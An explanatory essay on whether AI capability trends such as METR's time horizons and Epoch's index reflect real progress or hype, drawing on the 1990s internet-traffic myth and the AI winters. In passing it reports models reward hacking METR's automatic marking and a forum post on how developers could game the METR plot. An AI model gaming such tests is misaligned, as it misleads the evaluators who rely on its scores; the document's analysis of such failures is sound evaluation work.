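# Measured AI Progress and AI Hype: Can Capability Trends Be Separated from Sentiment and Valuation?

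## What are capability trends, hype and valuation?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by testing each new system and plotting its score against its release date. The line through the best scores shows a capability trend, which is the change over time in the best measured performance of AI systems on a stated measure. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how AI researchers and Wall Street investors closely study one chart in particular, from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. Large investments depend on the answer, and many of the people who build, fund and write about AI stand to gain if the line rises. Judging whether the line reflects the technology or the enthusiasm around it first requires some definitions, beginning with the tests.

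### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A system's score is usually the share of tasks it completes. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a researcher at METR, describes what typically happens to a benchmark. Systems do badly when the test is new, developers improve them, and eventually the best ones score 100%, or as close to it as the test's faulty questions allow. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them.

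Saturation makes a single benchmark a poor measure of a long trend. If one system scores 97% and its successor 98%, the successor may be slightly better or enormously better, because the test has no harder questions to distinguish the two cases. The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale, where every system too weak for the test scores about zero. Switching to a harder test doesn't extend the trend, because a 30% on the new test has no fixed relation to a 95% on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that benchmarks do not predict one another. For example, nobody could have foreseen from the speech recognition scores of 2013 that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

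In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind METR's chart, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) graded tasks by how long they take people. They wanted one scale that could cover both GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that could write complex programs.

### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates time horizons in stages.

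METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, whom it pays to do the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a very slow worker affects less than an ordinary average (times of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half). Kwa and colleagues list tasks that range from identifying the shell script among four file names (three seconds) to fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours). Where METR has no usable human times, it uses estimates, most often for the longest tasks. In its January release of an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, METR (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more.

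METR then runs the AI system several times on every task inside a harness, which is the software that supplies the system's tools, memory, prompts and retries. An automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail. Systems pass nearly all the tasks that take people seconds and fail most of those that take people many hours, so the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The last stage puts a smooth curve through those passes and fails. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 100% and 0%, and fits it against the logarithm of task length, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten minutes to twenty. Let h be the 50% horizon and n the number of doublings by which a task is longer than h. The predicted chance of success is then

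p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × n))

where β, the slope, governs how fast success falls with each doubling. The fitting procedure searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. (METR writes its formula with natural logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use doublings, as here; the choice alters only the units of the slope.)

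Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 1.2, e^1.2 is about 3.32, and the chance of success is 1/4.32, or about 23%. The same formula gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the task must be shorter than the 50% horizon by ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.31 doublings, which makes it about 12 minutes long.

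| Length of task for a person | Doublings from the 60-minute horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | −1 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 14% |

The slope matters as much as the 50% horizon. With the same 50% horizon of 60 minutes but a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be about 23 minutes and success on four-hour tasks about 12%. The gentler slope of 0.6 is more realistic. It makes the 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter.

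A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI system can work alone. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, an AI system is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The odds of success also vary among two-hour tasks rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and the tasks come mainly from software.

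METR plots each system's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025. Over that period, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which is nearly twelve doublings. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives later horizons of three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the latter with a very wide margin of error.

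Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so nothing in the method forces the horizons to grow exponentially. But they question whether equal multiples on the chart represent equal improvements. Reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

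### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, dealt with saturation in another way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score, estimated from results on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, called stitching. Suppose an old model and a new one have never taken the same test, but a third model has taken both tests. The third model's results show how much harder one test is than the other, so the old and new models can be placed on a common scale. Overlaps like this connect many models and benchmarks on the same scale.

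The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners developed for human tests. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers at the same time, each from the other. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that Epoch built on similar lines:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. If a = 1, that chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. METR uses the same logistic curve but bases difficulty on human working time, whereas item response theory infers it from the AI models' results.

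That lets Epoch use almost any benchmark, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index lacks the plain meaning that hours and minutes have. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences between scores are meaningful but ratios aren't, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that estimated capabilities rise roughly linearly over time, although the calculation uses neither dates nor computing power.

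A single overall score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies by field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164. Epoch has also moved the index to a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with the data. Barry says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

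*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the highest ECI score in November 2026 as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

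### Sentiment, valuation, hype and bubbles

Sentiment is how optimistic or pessimistic investors, the press and the public are about AI. The most direct way to measure it is to survey people. Analysts also count news articles and grade their tone, or track how often people search for a phrase. Search volume is the crudest measure because it only records attention, and people search for "AI" when they are frightened as well as when they are excited.

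Valuation is the price that investors put on a company. For a listed company, it is the share price times the number of shares, and it changes throughout the trading day. A private company gets a new valuation only when it raises money. If a fund pays $10 billion for 5% of the shares, the company is valued at $200 billion until the next funding round, even if investors' opinions change in the meantime. That figure may reflect the judgement of only a few investors.

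Since a share is a claim on future profits, valuations respond strongly to expectations. In the simplest textbook formula, a company's value is next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the profit growth they expect. If they demand 10% and expect 5% growth, the company is worth 20 times next year's profit. If they expect 7% growth instead, it is worth about 33 times that profit. Its value rises by two thirds with no change in its products or next year's profit. But share prices don't measure sentiment alone, because a fall in interest rates or a real improvement in the business would also raise them.

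Hype means expectations or claims about AI that exceed what the evidence supports. Sentiment can be high without hype, as when investors are very optimistic and have good grounds for it. Identifying hype requires comparing a particular claim with the evidence for it, which surveys and search counts don't do. This is also a reason for caution about the hype cycle, the supposed course of a technology's reputation from excitement through disappointment to sober use. Marcus compares claims with evidence in this way in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He praises METR's technical report for its careful qualifications but objects that METR's own blog and tweets dropped them, after which people on social media stretched the result to "most" messy intellectual tasks of over an hour within a year.

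A bubble is a period in which asset prices stand far above what long-run earnings justify. Nobody can observe those earnings in advance, so economists usually identify a bubble by the collapse that follows it, and until then its existence is a matter of opinion. In October 2025, 54% of respondents to Bank of America's fund manager survey thought that AI stocks were in a bubble, up from 41% a month earlier. A bubble would mean that the prices of those stocks were too high, which could be true even if AI systems were improving exactly as fast as the charts indicate.

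### How the pieces could affect one another

True capability is what AI systems can actually do, and nobody can see it directly. People see measured capability, a score that depends on true capability but also on the choice of tasks, the harness, and whether the test questions had leaked into the system's training data. Good scores raise sentiment, as do new products, sales figures and executives' promises. Better sentiment raises valuations, which lets a company raise more money by selling the same stake. Selling 5% of the company brings in $10 billion at a valuation of $200 billion, but only $5 billion at $100 billion. The company invests the money in chips, data centres and researchers, which raise true capability some months or years later and complete a feedback loop.

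Valuation can affect measured capability without changing true capability, because a company whose next funding round depends on a good score has a motive to tune its system to the test. Sentiment can affect how people interpret a score, but not the score itself.

"It's all hype" can therefore mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Hype could falsify the measurement if commercial pressure raises scores while the underlying ability rises less, or not at all. *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could happen. When leading systems had horizons of one to four hours, in 2025, METR's data held only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of the tasks were public, so a developer could have trained towards them, perhaps without intending to. The post does not establish that any developer did so, and its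 author disclaims any criticism of METR. If falsification were the main reason for the gains, they should shrink on a held-out test, whose questions the developers could not have seen.

A second meaning is that hype finances real gains. In this case the scores are accurate and the systems do improve, but they improve at this pace because excited investors pay for it. The Indian Express reports hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising, and Bogaart and colleagues find that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Investors could be wrong about future profits and still fund better systems, since a chip works equally well whether or not its buyer earns the money back. A held-out test would not detect this kind of hype, because the gains are real. A trend that slowed some time after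 funding fell would be a sign of it.

Or hype may affect only how people interpret the measurement. In a January note, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors stands by the core results but complains that many people overstate their precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support (METR, 2026). The note says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, yet The Indian Express describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to beat each other's scores. Second Thoughts describes a larger error, in which many readers took the 2025 paper to confirm that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, although the paper's tasks were tidy, self-contained and almost all technical. A new benchmark would not fix either error, because the chart could be accurate and people would still draw the wrong conclusions from it.

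All three claims can be true at once, to different degrees for different tests, and how someone should forecast AI progress depends on which one dominates. If the scores are false, the forecaster should discount the trend. If they are true but depend on investors' money, the forecaster should trust the trend only as long as the funding lasts, and must partly forecast capital markets too. If the scores are only being misinterpreted, the forecaster can keep the trend and discard much of the commentary.

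## Why might capability scores be insulated from market sentiment?

A capability score depends on the tasks, the marking rule and the system being tested. People who trust the trend lines argue that market excitement can affect only the system. Evaluators settle the tasks and the marking rule before they run a model, and neither share prices nor opinions about AI enter the calculation. Some evaluators are independent of the developers and can keep the questions secret. Measures that different groups built separately also show the same rapid improvement. If all of this holds, investors' enthusiasm can raise a score only by funding a system that completes more tasks, which is real progress.

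### Fixing the test in advance

METR's staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. If they tuned the harness on the test tasks, they could keep adjusting it until the score looked right. A program scores the runs against criteria set beforehand, as METR explains on its measurements page.

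Scoring still involves some human judgement. Models sometimes satisfy the marking program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, so several reviewers examine suspicious runs and decide whether to change the marks. These decisions, like METR's estimates of how long some tasks take, are about specific runs or tasks and don't require a view on where AI is heading.

People who diagnose bubbles use different inputs from those used to measure capability. The analyst Azeem Azhar, whose method Fortune (2025) describes, tracks economic strain, industry strain, revenue momentum, valuation heat and funding quality. All five could worsen in a year without changing any METR result, because the same model, given the same tasks in the same harness, should score about the same in a crash as in a boom.

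The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, tries to test every company's models the same way. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles whose rules the test-taker has to work out. ARC Prize started verifying scores because companies use different prompts and questions, which makes their own figures hard to compare. It now runs the models itself with published code, spends at most $10,000 on a run, and reports a single run instead of an average.

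Money affects which models ARC Prize tests. Under its ARC Prize Verified policy, a company that sells access to its models must take in more than $10 million a month to qualify for the main leaderboard. The reasoning is that a company with many paying customers needs a model that works on their varied problems, so commercial pressure leaves it less room to build one that is good only at ARC's puzzles.

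### Keeping the questions secret

A fixed test is of little use if developers have seen the questions. The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report top scores only on these two sets. Very few people can see the private tasks. The semi-private tasks are less secure because leading commercial models run on their developers' servers, so testing those models means sending the questions to those servers.

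ARC Prize and METR require the companies that run the models to delete private questions and answers afterwards, an arrangement known as zero data retention. Outsiders can't easily check that a company complies. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, so it releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year.

It also compares scores on the semi-private tasks with scores on the public ones, which anyone can train on. Suppose models usually score 15 points higher on the public tasks. If the gap shrinks to 3 points, developers may have obtained the semi-private tasks too. But the gap would also shrink for a very strong model, which might score 99% on one set and 98% on the other, so the check is of little use once a benchmark is close to saturation. Even if the test stays perfectly secret, developers can still train on thousands of similar puzzles.

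### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded mostly by donations from foundations and wealthy individuals, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing from those companies to run their models. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free access to models as an example. She also said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, which its current policy rules out.

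Epoch AI has closer ties to the industry. Its largest donor, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. But Epoch AI also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it developed FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with OpenAI, whose models are tested on it. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which links its finances directly, if only slightly, to AI valuations. It reasons that gains on these stocks would give it more money when its work matters most.

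ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies and discloses them. Sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks and can't delay a result. Staff and board members with a stake in a company, including shares or a pending job, take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review the testing policy.

These rules make it difficult for a company to buy a score, but they don't remove evaluators' own interest in the results. METR exists to warn about catastrophic risks from AI, and a steep capability trend probably attracts more attention and donations than a flat one. But METR has also published results that point the other way. *Why donate?* lists among METR's achievements a randomised trial in which experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

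### A constant bias leaves the slope alone

Even a biased test can measure the rate of progress correctly. Suppose the measured horizon M is the true horizon T multiplied by an inflation factor B, which equals 1 when the test is accurate. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log M = log T + log B

On a logarithmic chart, the slope of the measured line is the slope of the true line plus the slope of log B, where B is the inflation factor. If B is always 2, every measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, but log B is constant, so the measured line runs parallel to the true one and the doubling time is correct. Only an inflation factor that keeps growing can make progress look permanently faster than it is. The same reasoning applies to the ECI without logarithms, because the ECI rises roughly in a straight line. Adding five points to every model's score raises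 that line without changing its slope.

Inflation in the measured horizon would have to grow quickly to account for a faster trend. Suppose the true doubling time had stayed at seven months while the measured one fell to four. In a year, the true horizon would grow by 2^(12/7), or about 3.28-fold, and the measured horizon by 2^3, or 8-fold. Inflation would then have to grow by 8/3.28, or about 2.4-fold, every year.

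| Years elapsed | True horizon, doubling every 7 months | Measured horizon if inflation is always twofold | Measured horizon, doubling every 4 months | Inflation needed for the 4-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour | none |
| 1 | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 8 hours | 2.4-fold |
| 2 | 10.8 hours | 21.5 hours | 64 hours | 5.9-fold |
| 3 | 35 hours | 71 hours | 512 hours | 14.5-fold |

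After three years, a model with a measured horizon of 512 hours would have a true horizon of 35 hours, and its users would probably notice the error. For the 3.6-month doubling that The Information reported, inflation would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year. A proven case of score inflation would show that B is above 1 for one model on one test, but not whether B is growing.

The level still matters to anyone forecasting a date. If scores are twice as high as they should be, models appear to reach every threshold one doubling early, which is seven months too soon on the slower trend. In its January note on the limits of the time horizon, METR nevertheless treats the slope as more important than any one model's horizon. Many of the choices critics question mainly affect the level. Using the arithmetic rather than the geometric mean of the human times would raise the averages by about 25%,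 and hiring faster engineers would shorten those times. As long as METR makes the same choice throughout, the trend line moves up or down without becoming much steeper.

An error at one end of the trend line changes its slope, but the effect is smaller when the trend covers a long period. According to the January note, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A rough calculation from the endpoints, GPT-2 in February 2019 and o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, supports this. The doubling time would be about 5.4 months with the lower GPT-2 figure and 6.7 months with the higher one, even though the higher figure is six times the lower.

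Short trends lack this protection. The note relays a concern from Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, about the estimated lengths of the longer tasks. If METR overestimates how long those tasks take, the error affects only the recent models that can complete them. Suppose METR's estimates are accurate for short tasks but twice too high for long ones, and the best models move from the short to the long tasks within a year. If the true horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles 1.7 times in that year. The error adds one more doubling, so the measured doubling time falls to 4.4 months. A single twofold error could produce most of the apparent acceleration for a year, but it couldn't sustain it. The insulation argument is much stronger for the rise since 2019 than for a change of pace in the last year or two.

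### Do separate measures really agree?

Agreement between measures would make a hidden bias less likely, provided their errors have different causes. Statisticians can calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of agreement. If k measures are equally noisy and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent measures. Three measures with unrelated errors count as three. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.5, and with a correlation of 0.8 as only about 1.15. Nobody has established the right correlation for AI benchmarks, but there are several reasons to think it is well above zero.

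Some measures share tasks. METR's time horizon and RE-Bench, METR's own set of machine-learning research tasks, sometimes appear as separate evidence, but METR uses RE-Bench tasks to calculate the time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, only seven of the 170 tasks in the original suite come from RE-Bench, while 97 are software tasks from HCAST and 66 are very short tasks from SWAA. But the RE-Bench tasks take people at least eight hours, so they matter most for the strongest models' scores.

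The ECI is more separate because it combines many benchmarks from different sources. Even so, Epoch AI worked with METR on a software engineering benchmark in 2025, and both organisations have received support from Schmidt Sciences and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More importantly, they test models from the same few developers, who train those models in similar ways. According to the January note, developers can also train models on any task that a program can mark. If models improve faster on such tasks than on other work, every automatically marked benchmark will overstate progress, however independent the evaluators are.

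Automatic marking also doesn't make the choice of tasks objective. According to the January note, METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. This is sensible, since a task that no model will manage for 20 years can't distinguish between today's models. But it leaves out much of the work on which progress might be slow. There are also only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so each accounts for seven percentage points of the success rate in that range.

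Other choices would have produced very different numbers. METR found that horizons for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance programming jobs, success was unrelated to a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. The note's author doesn't know why. Transformer argues that METR should have led with a graph of tasks its own authors consider closer to real engineering work, and that the result would then have had less impact.

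Distinguishing level from slope addresses part of this criticism. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, with different absolute horizons. At a seven-month doubling time, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter amounts to a delay of roughly three to four years. That would be a large error for someone predicting when AI could take over office work, but it wouldn't mean that progress in software was an illusion. Kirgis (2026) takes a similar position in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*. He accepts that METR's tasks suit AI models and calls most other benchmarks "basically garbage", but he thinks the METR plot refutes the strongest version of the claim that progress had stalled.

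### Trend lines against market indicators

In November 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania and a critic who writes as Mouthy Infidel disagreed about which evidence to trust. As Hanania quotes him, Mouthy Infidel argues that METR's measurements, the ECI and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth, and that extending those trends implies "very short timelines" to transformative AI. Hanania responds that people who see AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or the end of the world listen to people in the industry. He also cites an article by the technology writer Ramez Naam to argue that such graphs can mislead.

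Supporters of trend lines value them because they require little theory. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* compares METR's approach with Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting method that estimated how much computing AI would need by comparing it with biological brains. METR measures what systems actually do, which leaves less to dispute. The post proposes growth in AI companies' revenue as even more direct evidence, since people are paying more and more for the systems. A reply to the post objects that an investment bubble, or useful but narrow products, could explain the same growth.

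Capability scores that are insulated from market sentiment can still be a poor guide to the next five years, even if they record the past perfectly. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls it the "trillion pound baby fallacy" to assume that such a trend will continue, since a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling it until college. He applies the argument both to METR's graph and to a forecast that Anthropic will have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030. Mouthy Infidel's conclusion therefore also requires that whatever produced the trend will continue, and the evaluators' independence doesn't show that it will.

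The case for market indicators is that traders lose money when they are wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen wants people who predict an AI catastrophe to back their predictions with trades, because markets should react before it happens. Prices also reflect information that benchmarks leave out, including whether customers will pay for what the models can do.

But share prices answer a different question. Basil Halperin, an economist whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, considers them a poor signal of AI progress. When he spoke, the two leading AI companies were still private. Competition could also leave OpenAI and Anthropic like Uber and Lyft, with a widely used product and modest profits, and fear of dangerous AI could push shares down as the technology improved. He prefers real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. In the standard textbook model,

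real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. If γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% a year raises the real interest rate by three percentage points.

In the discussion under *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, one commenter objected that critics dismissed METR's trend for having too few data points but relied on the interest rate, a single number that also responds to things like fears about tariffs. Markets may also be unable to price the most extreme outcomes, since a trader who bets correctly on human extinction could not collect the winnings. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* observes that insurers struggle to cover AI risks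 because they have too little evidence to estimate the probabilities.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same kind of evidence to judge both what AI systems can do now and how they will affect the economy. Low interest rates, for example, are some evidence that investors don't expect an economic transformation soon, but they are no reason to doubt that a model passed the tasks METR set it.

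## What happened to measured progress in earlier technology booms?

Earlier technology booms are over, so we can compare what investors believed at the time with what the technology did. The internet boom of the late 1990s is the most relevant to AI charts because investors relied on a growth rate that looked like a measurement but was wrong.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

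In April 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce stated in *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6-fold a year (2^(365/100)). A few pages later, the department attributed the figure to an estimate by UUNet, which ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance lines that join networks together). The Associated Press soon reported the doubling without that attribution, as something "the government said".

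In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, Dreazen traced the figure to a 1997 Inktomi white paper that quoted Mike O'Dell, UUNet's chief scientist. Dreazen found that UUNet's parent company, WorldCom, was the only source behind the government reports that repeated the figure. People familiar with UUNet also told him that it routinely counted the capacity of its lines as traffic, whether or not that capacity was used. This meant that installing more fibre raised UUNet's reported growth, which was in turn a reason to install more.

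WorldCom conceded by 2002 that traffic had rarely if ever doubled in 100 days. It denied misleading anyone and said the figure had referred to the capacity of its backbone. Min (2010) also reproduces an exchange in which Jessica Yu, an engineer who had worked at UUNet, pointed out that one company's traffic differed from the internet's.

People outside UUNet repeated the claim for years. *Internet growth*, which Odlyzko wrote at AT&T's research laboratory, quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, who wrote in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that the doubling proved supply could not meet demand in the next few years. The chairman of London's main internet exchange claimed that traffic at his own exchange was doubling every 100 days, but Odlyzko points out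 in *Internet traffic growth* that the exchange's statistics showed a doubling time of more than 200 days.

### How researchers checked it

The correction came early, in October 1998, when *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated growth at about 100% a year. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) later published the yearly estimates below, using "doubling" loosely for annual growth between 70% and 150%. The last column is calculated from that paper's 1996 figure.

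| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days after 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claim had once been nearly true. From the end of 1994 to the end of 1996, internet traffic grew about 92-fold, doubling every 112 days, as web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online. Growth then fell back to its earlier pace, but people kept quoting the faster rate. By the end of 2000, that rate overstated traffic more than a thousandfold.

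Public information was enough to show that something was wrong with the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko started with the 15 terabytes a month that the backbone carried at the end of 1994, when the US government still funded it and published its statistics. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, which would bring traffic to about 240 million terabytes a month after six years. Divided among 500 million users, a generous estimate, that is 1.5 million bits per second for each user, day and night. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

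Believers fell back on the argument that people would fill any capacity companies built. When Britain's academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, it issued a press release citing brisk use of the new line as evidence of suppressed demand. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily figures and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On the Swiss academic network's transatlantic link, traffic grew 88% a year between 1996 and 2001, and tripling the capacity at the end of 1998 produced only a brief spurt in growth.

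The false figure lasted partly because data were scarce. CAIDA, a research group that studies internet measurement, noted that no real public traffic data existed after the government retired its backbone in 1995. But many engineers knew the figure was wrong. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed at the time. His summary of the replies, *off-topic*, describes veterans at large companies who were sure of this by the late 1990s but kept quiet, some out of loyalty to a small profession and some because the story helped them win budgets. Managers at AT&T's internet service had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. When Odlyzko showed them that it only doubled, many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, which meant the company was gaining market share.

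### What the money built, and what traffic did next

Telecom companies spent more than $100 billion on fibre between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Odlyzko calculates in *What caused the telecom crash* that long-distance fibre mileage grew fivefold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. Better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much, so total capacity grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

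The fourfold figure is lower than the internet's own growth because the internet was a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it took up 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing 100% a year. Private business lines and similar data services took up 45% and grew 40%, and voice calls took up the other 45% and grew 10%. Over four years that gives

0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

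If the internet's share had instead grown 12.6-fold a year, total demand would have risen about 2,500-fold, and 500 times the capacity would not have been enough. The building programme therefore made sense to anyone who believed the false growth figure.

Dreazen reports that by 2002 companies were using only 2.7% of the installed fibre and that most of the long-haul data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. Some in the industry disputed that there was a glut. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) cites figures from the consultancy TeleChoice, which found that more than 63% of routes between major US cities were at or near capacity. Both numbers can be right, because the excess was in dark fibre, which is in the ground but has no transmitters attached, and TeleChoice left it out.

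Internet traffic kept growing after the crash. The longest reliable series, reproduced in Odlyzko's *The Exaflood*, comes from ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network. ESnet's traffic grew about 84% a year in the decade to June 2000 and about 85% a year in the next seven years. Because a research network had little to do with telecom investors or home users, this is weak evidence about the wider internet, where Odlyzko put growth at mostly 50% to 60% a year by 2008. In *The Growth Rate* (2017), he describes a gradual decline in the growth rate over almost two decades, unlike the collapse in telecom shares.

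All three meanings of "it's all hype" apply to this episode: the growth figure was false, the excitement it caused attracted funding for real advances in fibre optics, and people who had a correct figure for 1996 mistook it for a permanent rate.

### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funders and the public lose faith in AI. Historians usually count two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain ended its support for AI research at all but a few universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did not replace its five-year programme on speech understanding when it ended in 1976. The second winter began when the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987.

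Computer chess had a continuous measure throughout, because programs played rated games against people. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is d points above an opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 76% for a 200-point lead. This is the same logistic curve that METR and Epoch AI use. MIT's Mac Hack VI had a rating of about 1500 in 1967. Belle, from Bell Labs, reached about 2250 in 1983, and Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built, reached about 2550 at the end of the 1980s. That is roughly 50 points a year across both winters. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

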